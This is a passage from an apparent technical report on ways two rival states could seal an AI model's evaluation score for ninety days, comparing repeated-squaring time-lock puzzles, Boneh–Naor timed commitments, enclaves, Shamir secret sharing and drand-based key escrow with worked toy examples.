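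In April 2023 the Foundation invited a group of cryptographers to attack the function, and within three days they had refuted the claim. Their best method relies on the fact that the fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots. In outline, it works like this:

1. The attacker prepares a table of the fifth roots of many small primes. The prime modulus never changes, so one table serves for every round.
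2. To find the root of x, the attacker multiplies x by the fifth powers of a huge number of random values, each on its own processor.
3. One of the products happens to break up entirely into small primes. The attacker looks up their roots and multiplies them together.
4. Dividing by the random value used for that product leaves the fifth root of x.

Each of these steps is short, and the long search in step 2 runs in parallel. Leurent and colleagues estimate that 2^29 (about 540 million) processors, each about the size of one multiplier circuit, would make the computation about twenty times faster. The estimate ignores the time signals take to travel between processors, and they say it is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine. The speed-up would still break the security claim in theory, and the older proposals Sloth++ and VeeDo rested on the same assumption.

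Katz and colleagues' proof does not rule out a similar attack on repeated squaring, because the attack treats the remainders as ordinary whole numbers and breaks them into primes, which their model excludes. The size of the numbers probably does protect repeated squaring. A 2,048-bit number is far less likely than a 255-bit one to break up into small primes, and Herold and colleagues say that a larger prime could in theory stop the attack on MinRoot too. They also note that cryptographers had studied MinRoot much less than squaring puzzles.

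Their broader worry is that the field has little experience of this kind of attack. Using half a billion processors to make one short calculation slightly faster is so wasteful that hardly anybody had studied it, but a state that badly wanted to read a rival's result early might accept the waste. Hash functions have had decades of scrutiny, but Guan, Riazanov and Yuan (2025), in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model*, showed that an idealised hash function alone can't provide a verifiable delay function. The Foundation's researchers recommended against using delay functions in Ethereum for now.

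### Factoring around the lock

The puzzle's delay depends on n being hard to factor. The organisers of a 2019 hacking contest set a copy of LCS35 with a weak n, and 120 entrants solved it. In *Time Capsule*, goulov and ice describe how they factored n and then used the maker's shortcut. With a properly chosen n of 2,048 bits, the realistic threat is a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, a 1994 method for factoring numbers quickly on such a machine.

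Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer have fallen fast. Researchers measure its size in physical qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Physical qubits are so error-prone that it takes many of them to do the work of one reliable qubit. The 2010 estimate was about a billion physical qubits, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026). Gidney and Ekerå lowered it to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). In 2025, Craig Gidney estimated that fewer than a million could do it in under a week, as Computer Weekly reported in *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days*. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowered the estimate to about 100,000.

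The lowest figures of 2026 assume quite different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) considers qubits made of single atoms. With 26,000 of them, factoring a 2,048-bit number could take about seven months, according to Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits*. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, consider superconducting "cat" qubits, which naturally resist one of the two main kinds of error. They estimate 3.14 days with 22,593 of these qubits, or an hour and a quarter with about 611,000.

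Nobody has such a machine. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit goes about a hundred years without a bit flip (one kind of error), but the company behind it has measured 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need some 45,000 qubits if each went about an hour without a bit flip. The largest array of atomic qubits so far has 6,100, and it isn't a working computer for this purpose.

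Falling estimates mainly endanger long locks. For a thirty-year lock made in 2010 with an n of 2,048 bits, the estimated size of the machine has already fallen more than 40,000-fold, and the lock has fourteen years left. A and B only have to assume that their rival won't have such a machine within ninety days. The machine that takes seven months wouldn't help either of them, because the lock would open first.

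A quantum machine that factored n in 3.14 days would open the ninety-day lock early, and adding more squarings would not help, because factoring takes the same time however long the lock is meant to last. But it would open the lock only a day and a half sooner than Cryptophage's chip, which existed in 2019, opens a ninety-day lock set for an ordinary processor. For a delay this short, a rival with fast conventional hardware is the more pressing risk. A and B can also reconsider the quantum threat before each new test, and choose a longer n or a different kind of lock if it has come closer.

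## How can the other side know that the sealed result is the real one?

Nobody can tell what a time-lock puzzle contains until someone has solved it. Suppose A's engineers see the score on day 0, make the puzzle themselves and send it to B. They could seal a page of random letters instead of the score, or make up the number that hides the key. B would square for ninety days, recover gibberish, and then have to argue with A about whether this was fraud or a software fault. Boneh and Naor pointed out that the receiver of the 1996 puzzle cannot check beforehand that it will open as promised. Their timed commitment, published in 2000, makes that check possible.

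### What a timed commitment guarantees

A timed commitment has the commit and reveal phases of an ordinary commitment, but if A refuses to reveal the message, B can force the commitment open. Forced opening gives B the message and a proof that A committed to it.

Boneh and Naor ask for three guarantees:

- *Binding.* A cannot open the commitment to a different message.
- *Soundness.* By the end of the commit phase, B is convinced that forced opening will produce the committed message within a time T.
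- *Privacy.* Anyone who computes for less than a shorter time t, even on thousands of processors, has at most a tiny advantage in telling the message from a random string.

T is the longest B may have to work, and t is the soonest a cheat could read the message, so A and B want the two to be close together. Fast chips create a gap between them. The two machines that solved LCS35 differed in speed by a factor of twenty.

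A plain puzzle does not guarantee soundness. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) uses a definition of soundness that extends the guarantee to outsiders. Any commitment with a valid proof must, except with negligible probability, yield both a message and a proof of the forced opening that anyone can verify. The second proof is necessary because a sender who refuses to open the commitment will not confirm its contents either. B could use this proof to show other governments what A had sealed, without them having to repeat ninety days of squaring.

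### How A proves that the lock will open

The scheme uses repeated squaring. Mahmoody and colleagues describe it as essentially the same idea as the 1996 puzzle, so advances in factoring threaten it too. The new part is a chain of waypoints that A publishes along the way, giving the remainders after 1, 2, 4, 8 squarings and so on, up to 2^k:

g^2, g^4, g^16, g^256, …, g^(2^(2^k)) (all mod N)

The waypoint in position i, counting from zero, is g^(2^(2^i)) mod N. With the toy numbers used earlier (N = 253 and a starting number g = 2) and k = 3, the waypoints are 4, 16, 9 and 31.

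A hides the message one bit at a time, using the remainders just before the last waypoint. To lock the bits 101, A takes the remainders after seven, six and five squarings, which are 36, 236 and 81. An even remainder gives a 0 and an odd one gives a 1, so these give 0, 0 and 1. A flips each message bit that lines up with a 1, which turns 101 into 100, and publishes 100. B needs 36, 236 and 81 to undo the flips, and none of them is in the chain.

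B now has to know that eight squarings really lead to 31. B could do the squarings in this toy case, but doing trillions of them would amount to forced opening. A therefore gives B a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The proof works link by link. Each exponent in the chain (2, 4, 16, 256) is the square of the one before, so A has to show that g and two neighbouring waypoints have the form g, g^x and g^(x²) for some x. B can check the first waypoint directly. If that one is right and every link holds, the last waypoint is right too. For the link from 9 to 31, where x is 16, the exchange could go like this:

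1. B picks a random challenge c, say 2, and commits to it without showing it.
2. A picks a random number r, say 7, and sends 2^7 mod 253, which is 128, and 9^7 mod 253, which is 4.
3. B reveals the challenge.
4. A answers with y = cx + r = 2 × 16 + 7 = 39.
5. B checks that 2^39 and 128 × 9^2 leave the same remainder mod 253 (248), and that 9^39 and 4 × 31^2 do too (49).

A had to send 128 and 4 before seeing the challenge. If the link were false, A could usually pass only by guessing the challenge and choosing those two numbers to fit it.

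In a real chain, x is so large that A can handle it only by using the secret factors of N to shrink it. The random r keeps the answer from revealing those factors. B could have written a convincing record of this exchange without A, by choosing the challenge and the answer first and working backwards, so B can't learn anything new from the record.

B's checks can still miss some false links. If A had published 123 instead of 31, the checks would have passed, because 123² and 31² leave the same remainder. An odd challenge would have exposed the switch. Numbers like 123 exist because the powers of 2 mod 253 repeat every 110 steps, and 110 has small factors. Boneh and Naor build g so that the length of its cycle has no prime factor below 128. A false chain then passes one run of the proof with a probability of at most 1 in 128. Ten runs, which A and B can do at the same time, reduce this to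 at most 2^-70, or about one in a billion trillion.

Boneh and Naor expect k to be between 30 and 50, and estimate that B needs to do at most about 1,000 exponentiations. This would take a few seconds on a machine that does a million squarings a second, while forced opening would take ninety days. A one-off proof about N itself can reduce the ten runs to one, but it would save much less work if A and B used a new N for every evaluation.

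The chain includes the remainder at the halfway point, so B can start there and do only half the squarings. On the same machine, a chain with k = 43 would therefore take about 51 days to force open and one with k = 44 about 102, and no value of k gives a time in between. Two states that wanted ninety days would need to space the waypoints differently. Boneh and Naor describe one such spacing for another protocol and say that the proof has to change to match.

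Here A generates N and can safely know its factors, since A already knows the message. If many people share one N, somebody has to generate it and then delete the factors. *Efficient CCA Timed Commitments in Class Groups* (2022) lists this trusted setup as one of the main reasons few people use timed commitments, and proposes a scheme based on class groups to avoid it.

### A sound lock on a false score

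The proof covers only the squarings, not the message. In the toy example, A could have published any three bits in place of 100, and each would decode to some message. If the model scored 70, A could seal "20", and B would recover "20" on schedule with a valid proof that A had sealed it.

One remedy is for A to prove something about the contents as well. Thyagarajan, Bhat and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiable Timed Signatures Made Practical*, do this for digital signatures. Their scheme lets anyone check that a lock contains a valid signature on a known message before starting to solve it. It could run as follows:

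1. The sender splits the signature into forty shares, any twenty-one of which can rebuild it, and locks each share in its own puzzle.
2. The receiver picks twenty of the puzzles at random, and the sender opens them on the spot.
3. The receiver checks that the twenty shares are genuine. They are one too few to rebuild the signature, so it stays secret.
4. If even one of the other twenty puzzles holds a good share, solving it will complete the signature.

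The sender could cheat only by putting junk in exactly the twenty puzzles that the receiver leaves closed. There are about 138 billion ways to choose twenty puzzles from forty, so this almost never works. With forty shares, Thyagarajan and colleagues' software took just under ten seconds to check a lock on a widely used kind of signature. They also found a way to merge the unopened puzzles into one. Otherwise, a receiver with twenty processors could solve them all at once, while a receiver with one would have to solve them one at a time.

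This works because anyone can test whether a signature is valid. There is no such public test for a score, since 20 and 70 both look like scores and only the evaluation itself can show which is true. A proof about the contents would have to show that a particular model earned the sealed score on a particular set of questions. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle cover any ordinary computation, but for a large model the proof would probably take far more computing than the evaluation. Whoever produced it would also need both A's weights and B's questions, and neither state is willing to let the other have both.

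The other remedy is a program that runs in an attested enclave and both computes and seals the score. A and B read the program before the test, and B can use the attestation to verify that this program produced the file. No person handles the score between computing and sealing, so nobody can swap it.

With a proof about the contents, the states rely on mathematics and on the software that checks the proof, while with the enclave they rely on the chip and on their own reading of the program. If A extracted the chip's signing key, it could seal a false score in a sound time lock and attest that the score was real, and B might never find out. Under either remedy, B still needs some other way to know that the model A supplied is the one A uses.

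For a test of a large model, the enclave looks like the only practical choice for now. The program might as well output Boneh and Naor's proof too, since it takes so little extra computation. The proof would reveal a bug in the sealing code on day 0 instead of day 90, though it wouldn't detect a forged score. States that fully trusted the program could use something simpler. *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* considers a timed commitment for a similar purpose, but pairs a puzzle with an ordinary commitment because that is more efficient. The solver can then prove to others that it recovered the original solution.

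A host that can't read a sealed result may still be able to alter it. In the toy example, A could change the published bits from 100 to 000 without knowing the message, and B would recover 001 instead of 101. *Non-Malleable Time-Lock Puzzles and Applications*, by Freitag, Komargodski and colleagues, constructs puzzles that nobody can turn into puzzles for related messages without solving them first. For a single evaluation result, a signature from the enclave over the whole sealed file is enough, because any change would invalidate the signature. The ability to alter a sealed message matters more when rivals each seal their own. In an auction, a bidder could copy a competitor's sealed bid and raise it slightly without learning the amount.

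### Opening early by consent

Forced opening is a fallback for when A doesn't cooperate. If A does, B has almost nothing to compute. In the toy example, A would send 81, the remainder after five squarings. B squares it three times to get 236, 36 and 31, checks that 31 matches the last waypoint, and recovers the message from 81, 236 and 36. A 1,000-bit message takes about 1,000 squarings, or a millisecond.

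A knows that B can get the message anyway, so refusing to open the commitment only delays B. Boneh and Naor illustrate this with a coin toss between two parties who can't see each other. A commits to a bit, B announces a bit, A opens the commitment, and the coin is heads if the bits match. With an ordinary commitment, A could refuse to open whenever it disliked the result, and Cleve's impossibility theorem is based on this trick. If the commitment is timed, B can force it open and the result stands. A only has to insist that B announce a bit before B could have forced the commitment open.

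They make a similar point about auctions. A dishonest auctioneer could submit several fake bids under sealed commitments and later open only those just below the winning bid, which would push up the price when the winner pays the second-highest bid. A developer that ran a test five times and opened only the best result would be doing much the same. If every sealed bid or result can be forced open, the auctioneer or developer gains nothing by leaving one closed.

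When an enclave does the sealing, it erases its secrets afterwards, so the two states could not open the result early even if both wanted to. The program could allow early opening by agreement if it split the opening value (81 in the toy) into two random-looking halves and gave one to each state. If both governments agreed on day 40 not to wait, they could combine the halves and read the score at once. Unlike ordinary key splitting, this would not give either state a veto over eventual disclosure, because the other could still open the result by solving the puzzle.

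To be sure of reading the score on day 90, though, B must start squaring on day 0. If it waits until day 90 to see whether A cooperates, and A refuses, B won't read the score until day 180. A shorter puzzle wouldn't fix this, because B could then solve it before day 90. If B starts on day 0 and A opens the result early, B saves only the remaining days of computing. With fifty sealed results, B might run machines only for the few it cares about most and accept a possible delay on the rest.

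### Exchanging secrets without going first

Combining the halves recreates the original problem on a smaller scale. If A sends its half first, B can read the score and withhold its own half, leaving A to wait until the puzzle is solved. Boneh and Naor designed timed commitments largely for a similar case, in which two parties want to exchange signatures on a contract but neither will sign first.

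In the main version of their protocol, a signature is a square root, mod N, of a number computed from the contract. Each party has its own N and its own chain of waypoints. A multiplies its signature by the square roots of all its waypoints and sends B the product. B can check the product by squaring it, since the contract number and the waypoints are public. To extract the signature, B must divide out the roots. The square root of a waypoint is the remainder one squaring earlier, so finding the root of the last one takes nearly as long as a forced opening. B sends A the same kind of product.

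The two then take turns revealing roots, starting with the one that would take longest to compute. Each root A reveals roughly halves the computing B would still need to get A's signature without A's help, and vice versa. A party that quits is at most one root ahead, so the other needs about twice as long to finish, for example two days of computing instead of one.

Older protocols released the signature itself bit by bit. As Pinkas explains, that favours the side with more machines, which can try the remaining possibilities in parallel. Extra machines don't help with repeated squaring, but faster ones do, so Boneh and Naor's guarantee holds only if both sides compute at about the same speed. If A's chip were twenty times as fast as B's, B would need forty more days when A needed one.

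The exchange also takes many steps. Boneh and Naor prove that if forging a signature takes 2^50 times as much work as signing, any protocol that keeps the disadvantage to a factor of two needs at least fifty rounds. Computers can easily exchange fifty messages, but two governments could not do so by courier.

*Timed Fair Exchange of Standard Signatures* (Garay and Pomerance, 2003) later extended the method to standard signatures, because earlier versions worked only for special kinds. Another later paper, by Pinkas, combined timed commitments with the gradual release of a key, so that two parties can exchange the outputs of a joint computation in the same way. A and B could use something similar for their two halves.

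### Choosing who learns first, and by how much

An agreement might let the two states read the result on different days, for instance by giving the developer a month's head start to repair a dangerous flaw. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties*, by Azar, Goldwasser and Park, studies such delays in *secure multi-party computation*, which lets several parties compute something from their combined data without showing it to one another.

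Their main example is a set of research groups that would learn more by pooling patient records but fear losing credit to each other. A group's reward depends on how much its publication improves on the previous one, and shrinks the later it appears. The computation finds the best answer the pooled data allows, then gives each group in turn a better version of it, with the best going to the last group. Azar and colleagues argue that holding back good results in this way speeds up research overall, because many groups would otherwise refuse to share their data.

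The order in which groups get their results depends on the private data, so it can reveal something about that data. Every group therefore receives a scrambled string at each stage. One group unscrambles a result and the others find a blank, so each learns only its own place in the order.

The groups can create the delays by exchanging a fixed number of meaningless messages between one result and the next, but then they all have to stay online until the end. Alternatively, every group can receive a time-lock puzzle at the start, with longer puzzles for groups later in the order. A random number known only to the receiving group masks each result, so a rival who solves the puzzle first still can't read it.

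The puzzle lengths have to allow for differences in computing speed between the groups. If the fastest group computes twenty times as fast as the slowest, and the slowest should have time for at least ten steps between results, each puzzle must be 201 times as long as the one before. Three groups would get puzzles of 1, 201 and 40,401 steps. If the real difference in speed is larger than the groups assumed, the results may arrive in the wrong order, but they stay correct and the data stays private.

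The protocol guarantees the delays only if a majority of the participants are honest, so with two states, one cheat is enough to break the guarantee. The protocol then provides only what Azar and colleagues call prefix-fairness, which means that nobody gets a result before those ahead of them in the order. If A comes first, A can take its result and leave B with nothing. A working enclave avoids this problem because it can make both puzzles itself and release them together.

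Azar and colleagues also assume that participants submit true data. They think this is reasonable for scientists, whose reputations suffer when others can't replicate their work, but accept that businesses might lie. A government testing a weapon-related model may have an even stronger reason to lie.

A time lock that is secure alone may not be secure when combined with other protocols. Baum, David and colleagues write in *TARDIS* that security claims for systems built this way are "often shaky or plainly wrong". In an earlier version, from 2020, they add a notion of time to a standard framework for proving that protocols remain secure when run alongside others. They then construct a time-lock puzzle in that framework and use it for fair coin tosses. A and B would be combining a lock with an enclave, attestation and perhaps a gradual exchange of keys, so a proof about the lock alone would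 not cover most of their system.

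## Can independent key holders open the result on a date instead?

A timed commitment lets B check on day 0 that the lock will open, but B still has to spend ninety days squaring, and the opening date still depends on the speed of B's machine. Key escrow avoids both problems by having a group of outsiders hold the key and release it on day 90. However, the outsiders might sell the key early, refuse to release it or go out of business.

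### Splitting a key into shares

No single outsider should have the whole key. *Secret sharing* divides a key into shares so that any k of the n holders can rebuild it, but fewer than k learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the key is 42, there are five holders, and any two of them should be able to open the result. The enclave picks a random slope, say 17, and uses the line 42 + 17x. Each holder gets the line's value at its own x. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101, a prime number.

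| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 17 = 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 42 + 34 = 76 | 76 |
| 3 | 42 + 51 = 93 | 93 |
| 4 | 42 + 68 = 110 | 9 |
| 5 | 42 + 85 = 127 | 26 |

Two points determine a line. Holders 4 and 5 have shares 9 and 26, so the line rises by 26 − 9 = 17 at each step. Going back four steps from 9 gives 9 − 4 × 17 = −59, and adding 101 gives 42. Holders 1 and 2 can get the same result by doubling the first share and subtracting the second: 2 × 59 − 76 = 42.

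Without another share, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 59 at position 1. The key could be 0 with a slope of 59, or 1 with a slope of 58, and so on through all 101 possibilities, each equally likely. No amount of computing narrows them down, so unlike the squaring puzzle, the shares don't rely on an unproven assumption to keep the key secret. For a threshold of three, the enclave would use a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. Each further holder in the threshold adds another power of x.

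### Agents who store nothing

Under May's plan, the agents had to look after something for every user, possibly for years. Rivest and colleagues proposed agents who store nothing for anybody. Each agent publishes a new secret at regular intervals, say once a day, and offers to encrypt small messages under secrets it has not published yet. For A and B it would work like this:

1. The enclave encrypts the result with a random key K and splits K into shares, one for each agent.
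2. It sends each agent a share and asks for it back encrypted under the agent's secret for day 90.
3. Each agent returns the encrypted share, signed and dated, and keeps no copy. Agents encrypt on request but never decrypt.
4. The enclave publishes the encrypted result together with the encrypted shares.
5. On day 90 each agent publishes that day's secret, as it would have done anyway. Anyone can now decrypt the shares, and any k of them give K.

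Each agent's secrets form a chain in which anyone can work out the earlier ones from a later one, but not the reverse. Suppose an agent uses the toy puzzle's squaring mod 253, and its secrets for days 88 to 91 are 236, 81, 9 and 3. Anyone who has 9 can square it to get 81, then square 81 mod 253 to get 236. Getting from 9 to 3 requires finding a square root mod 253, which for a modulus of realistic size is as hard as factoring the modulus. The agent therefore builds its chain backwards, starting from a random secret for some distant date. If the agent is offline on day 90, this does little harm, because anyone can compute that day's secret from the one for day 91.

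Step 2 is awkward for A and B because the enclave has to exchange messages with every agent over A's cables, and A could cut the exchange off halfway. In an offline version, each agent publishes a public key for every future date and releases the matching private key when that date arrives, so the enclave can do all the encryption itself. This requires a long list of keys, which Rivest and colleagues put at about 3.6 megabytes per agent for one key a day over fifty years. The offline version also loses the convenient chain, since they saw no easy way to make one day's private key reveal the earlier ones.

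Rabin and Thorpe later designed a service in which several parties make such keys jointly. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler write in *tlock* that, as far as they know, nobody has put the service into practice. Their own scheme needs no list of keys and uses a network that was already running for another purpose.

### Encrypting to a round number

The network runs on drand (short for "distributed randomness"), open-source software that lets a group of organisations jointly publish an unpredictable number at fixed intervals. Blockchains and lotteries can use these numbers as randomness that nobody controls. Each one is the group's joint digital signature on the current round number. According to drand (2023), tlock uses the round number as the public key and the group's signature on it as the private key.

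The group's secret, s, exists only as shares. Each holder picks a random line, sends every other holder a point on it, and adds up the points it receives. If one holder picks 20 + 7x and another picks 22 + 10x, the lines add up to the earlier 42 + 17x. Holder 1's share is 27 + 32 = 59, and neither of the holders who picked the lines knows the secret, 42.

The scheme does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows how to recover the multiplier in any useful time on an ordinary computer. The scheme also needs a *pairing*, a function e that takes two points and moves their multipliers into an exponent:

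e(aG, bQ) = e(G, Q)^(ab)

Sealing and opening a result takes five steps:

1. The group publishes its public key P = sG, where G is a fixed point that everyone knows.
2. The enclave uses a public hash function to turn the number of the target round, ρ, into a point H(ρ).
3. The enclave picks an unpredictable number r and publishes U = rG. It computes e(P, H(ρ))^r, masks the key to the result with it, and erases the key, the mask and r.
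4. When round ρ arrives, each holder multiplies H(ρ) by its own share and publishes the answer. Any k of these answers combine into the signature π = sH(ρ).
5. Anyone can then compute e(U, π) and remove the mask.

The mask comes out the same both times because

e(P, H(ρ))^r = e(G, H(ρ))^(rs) = e(U, π)

In the toy example, let s be 42, let r be 5, and let H(ρ) be 7 times some fixed point. The enclave's exponent is 42 × 7 × 5 = 1,470. Holder 1 publishes 59 × 7 = 413 times the fixed point, and holder 2 publishes 76 × 7 = 532 times it. The shortcut for combining their shares also works on these points, giving 2 × 413 − 532 = 294 times the fixed point, and 294 is 42 × 7. The reader's exponent is 5 × 294 = 1,470, the same as the enclave's. On a real curve, everyone sees only the points, not the multipliers, so the holders can sign round after round without revealing 42.

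Anyone who kept r could remove the mask at once, so tlock relies on the enclave to erase r, as the squaring puzzle relies on it to erase p and q. The scheme derives r from the message and a random number, so a reader can recompute r after decrypting and reject an altered file. A could still replace the whole file with a freshly sealed one, so B also needs the enclave's signature.

In Gailly and colleagues' tests on a desktop processor, the faster of their two implementations locked a key in about two milliseconds and unlocked it in about one.

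The League of Entropy, the consortium that runs the main drand network, launched quicknet, a version suited to tlock, on 23 August 2023. Quicknet completes a round every three seconds (Romailler, 2023, *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*), so ninety days is 2,592,000 rounds. If the test ended at noon UTC on 1 January 2027, quicknet would be near round 35.33 million. The enclave would lock the result to a round near 37.93 million, due at noon on 1 April. That date does not depend on how fast B's chip is or whether B has a spare machine.

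### Who holds the shares?

In October 2023, 12 of the League's 22 nodes were needed to produce a signature, according to Romailler. Gailly and colleagues put the threshold at 13 of 23 when they wrote. They also reported that no cloud provider hosted more than 30% of the nodes, and that the United States, South America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. The drand code repository lists the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and University College London among the operators, though the list may be out of date. The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya joined in 2025, according to Randamu's *Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya Joins League of Entropy* (2025).

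The League has fewer members than nodes, so A and B would have to count shares by who controls them. In March 2023, 18 organisations ran more than 21 nodes, and drand's undated page *Join us as a partner!* refers to 15 independent organisations. Protocol Labs, which looked after drand for four years, has at least three nodes of its own. It spun off the drand team as a company called Randamu and, according to drand's *Announcing Randamu*, planned to maintain its nodes through the new company. Randamu also develops the software that the other members run.

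The League's network has a good record of releasing signatures on time, though the figures come from the project itself. According to drand (2020), the League took the network down in July 2020 to restart it from scratch. Gailly and colleagues report no downtime from the relaunch that August until their paper. The drand status page showed 100.0% uptime for the ninety days up to 28 February 2026, the same length as A and B's delay.

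The known interruptions were minor. *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) describes a software upgrade that stopped several test networks for about 45 minutes but did not affect the main network. *Inconsistent `/latest` caching responses* (drand, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the web address for the latest round sometimes returned an old round. Users could still get a round by asking for its number, as B would.

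A more serious fault threatened secrecy. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) explains that a version released in June 2024 let one node's operator send administrative commands to other operators' nodes. A rogue operator could have approved membership changes on everyone's behalf, expelled the other holders a few at a time and lowered the threshold until its own nodes met it. It could then have recovered s and opened every message sealed to the group, whatever its release date. A League member from the company StorSwift found the flaw in February 2025, and Randamu issued a fix the next day.

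McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on any major installation, because many people would have noticed the expulsions. But it lasted about eight months, long enough for two ninety-day locks to open and a third to be well under way. Reviewers had missed it despite reading every line of a 70,000-line change, and an audit had covered the cryptography. A threshold of 12 gives little protection if the same bug can compromise all twelve key holders. The person who found the flaw was writing a separate implementation of drand in another programming language, and a group of treaty key holders would do well to run at least two independent implementations.

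### Evaluation scores that open automatically

Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for supplying AI services and other digital goods, already uses drand to release evaluation scores. Participants called validators score the suppliers, and the rewards depend on the scores. The scores are public, so a validator can copy the latest consensus instead of testing the suppliers.

In the remedy described in Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, a validator encrypts its scores to a future drand round and submits them to the blockchain, where nobody can read them until that round arrives. Bittensor's *commit-weights* confirms that the blockchain then decrypts and applies the scores without any further action from the validator. A validator that changes its mind after submitting therefore can't keep its scores secret by refusing to reveal them. Bittensor's code also checks that the signatures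 it receives come from quicknet.

Hiding the scores doesn't always stop the copying. If the suppliers' performance hardly changes during the delay, the old scores are still nearly right when they are revealed, and Bittensor concedes that copying them still works.

A and B could borrow the last step, in which software fetches the key, opens the file and publishes the contents without waiting for an official's approval. The rest of their problem is harder than Bittensor's. A Bittensor validator seals scores that it wrote itself, and the encryption gives no evidence that it tested anyone. Those scores also lose most of their value quickly, whereas a government might put great effort into learning a weapons score ninety days early.

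### How many holders should it take?

A and B might prefer to appoint their own key holders, such as universities and agencies in countries that both tolerate. They then have to choose the threshold, k. Suppose there are n holders with one share each, and either rival can control at most b of them through loyalty, money or law.

A can open the result early if it controls k holders, so k must be at least b + 1. A can block the release if fewer than k holders remain without its own, so k can be at most n − b. The same limits apply to B, so neither state can do either thing alone if

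b + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − b

With nine holders and b = 3, k can be 4, 5 or 6. Suppose three holders favour A, three favour B and three favour neither. The table shows how many neutral holders A would have to win over in addition to its own three.

| Threshold | Neutral holders A needs to open early | Neutral holders A needs to block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |

A neutral holder that loses its share has the same effect as one that A persuades to block, so at a threshold of 6, a single broken disk would give each state its veto back. At 4, a single corrupt neutral could help A read the score without anyone else ever knowing. Five looks like the best choice, and it is the only threshold that still works if A and B have misjudged their rival and b is really 4.

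Spare holders also matter because if so many go offline that exactly k remain, each remaining holder has a veto. drand's *Security Model* describes an attacker who disables other nodes until only its own answer is missing. The attacker then collects the other answers, completes the signature in private, and decides when to release it. If the enclave has first encrypted the result under A's and B's own public keys, colluding holders learn nothing unless A or B helps them, so A and B are the only likely buyers of a stolen share.

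A and B can together keep the result sealed under any of the permitted thresholds for nine holders. They control six holders, so the three neutrals can't reach even a threshold of 4. If only B is due to receive the result, B can waive its right to read it and nobody else loses anything. But if the agreement promised the result to the public, the two governments could withhold it because it embarrassed them both.

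Joint blocking is impossible only if the neutral holders can reach the threshold by themselves, which requires k ≤ n − 2b. The two states can't open the result early together if k is at least 2b + 1. Each added protection needs more neutral holders, as the case of b = 3 shows:

| What the group must prevent | Smallest group | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Either rival opening early or blocking alone | 7 | 4 |
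| The same, plus both rivals blocking together | 10 | 4 |
| The same as the first row, plus both rivals opening early together | 10 | 7 |
| All of these | 13 | 7 |

If A and B have the only two copies of the sealed result, they can suppress it by deleting both, and even a group of thirteen key holders couldn't recover it. The neutral holders should therefore keep copies too.

Former holders also count towards b. When members join or leave, drand gives everyone new shares of the same secret. In the toy example, a new line of 42 + 30x would give holders 1 and 2 the shares 72 and 1. Combining an old share with a new one doesn't recover the secret. Holder 1's old 59 and holder 2's new 1 give 2 × 59 − 1 = 117, or 16 after subtracting 101. drand recommends changing shares often so that a thief can't collect enough of them over several years. But the two old shares, 59 and 76, still give 42. Enough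 former holders who kept their old shares could open anything sealed to the group, and none of them can prove that they deleted theirs. A group serving only A and B could avoid this by creating a new secret for every evaluation.

### Escrow compared with puzzles

Escrow is better on accuracy and cost, but it depends on people in a way that a puzzle doesn't.

| | Squaring puzzle | Key escrow |
|---|---|---|
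| Opening date | Depends on the solver's chip and starting day | A fixed date, within seconds on drand |
| Work for B | Ninety days of computing for each result | One download and a few milliseconds |
| Who can open early | Anyone with a much faster chip | Any k holders, or a thief with k shares |
| Who can block, once B has the file | Nobody | Any n − k + 1 holders |
| Whom a court can order to act | Only the states and their own staff | Every holder |

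The difference in computation grows with the number of results, because every puzzle needs its own run of squarings, while fifty results locked to the same drand round all open with one 48-byte signature. The drand network's members run their nodes without pay, but the network still needs funding. *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)* (Rekhan and Daniels, 2026) lists a grant of $120,000 for operating and maintaining drand. Filecoin is a storage network that depends on drand's random numbers. When he described the 2024 flaw, McClurg wrote that the project had been unable to fund rewards for people who report bugs.

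Quantum computers threaten both kinds of lock, but a shared network gives an attacker more time. An attacker has only ninety days to factor a fresh n. The League's public key stays the same for years, so an attacker could start on it long before A and B ran their test. An attacker who broke it could open every message sealed to that key. Simple escrow, in which each holder keeps a share, avoids this weakness, although the enclave still has to encrypt the shares to deliver them.

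Courts and governments can pressure key holders because they know where to find them. Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* describes the association that looks after the League as a Swiss body based in Zug. A judge could order a holder to hand over its share, withhold it, or keep quiet about either. The locations of a holder and its servers matter as much as the holder's loyalty. Under the League's 30% limit, one cloud provider could host at most six of 23 nodes, too few to open a result early or block it.

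A public network has some protection against an order to block. Its members sign a round number and can't tell which messages depend on it, so withholding the signature would affect everyone who uses that round. A coalition of holders could still skip the round that A cares about. The enclave can guard against that by masking the same key separately for several rounds, perhaps an hour apart, so that any one of them would open the result. An order to sign a round early is more dangerous, because holders could obey it without any visible interruption.

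A and B could also combine the two methods by having the enclave put the same key in escrow and in a puzzle. Either one opens the result, so holders who refuse on day 90 can only delay its release. The puzzle would have to take at least 90 days on the fastest chip that A might have, so B would solve it late unless B had an equally fast chip running from day 0.

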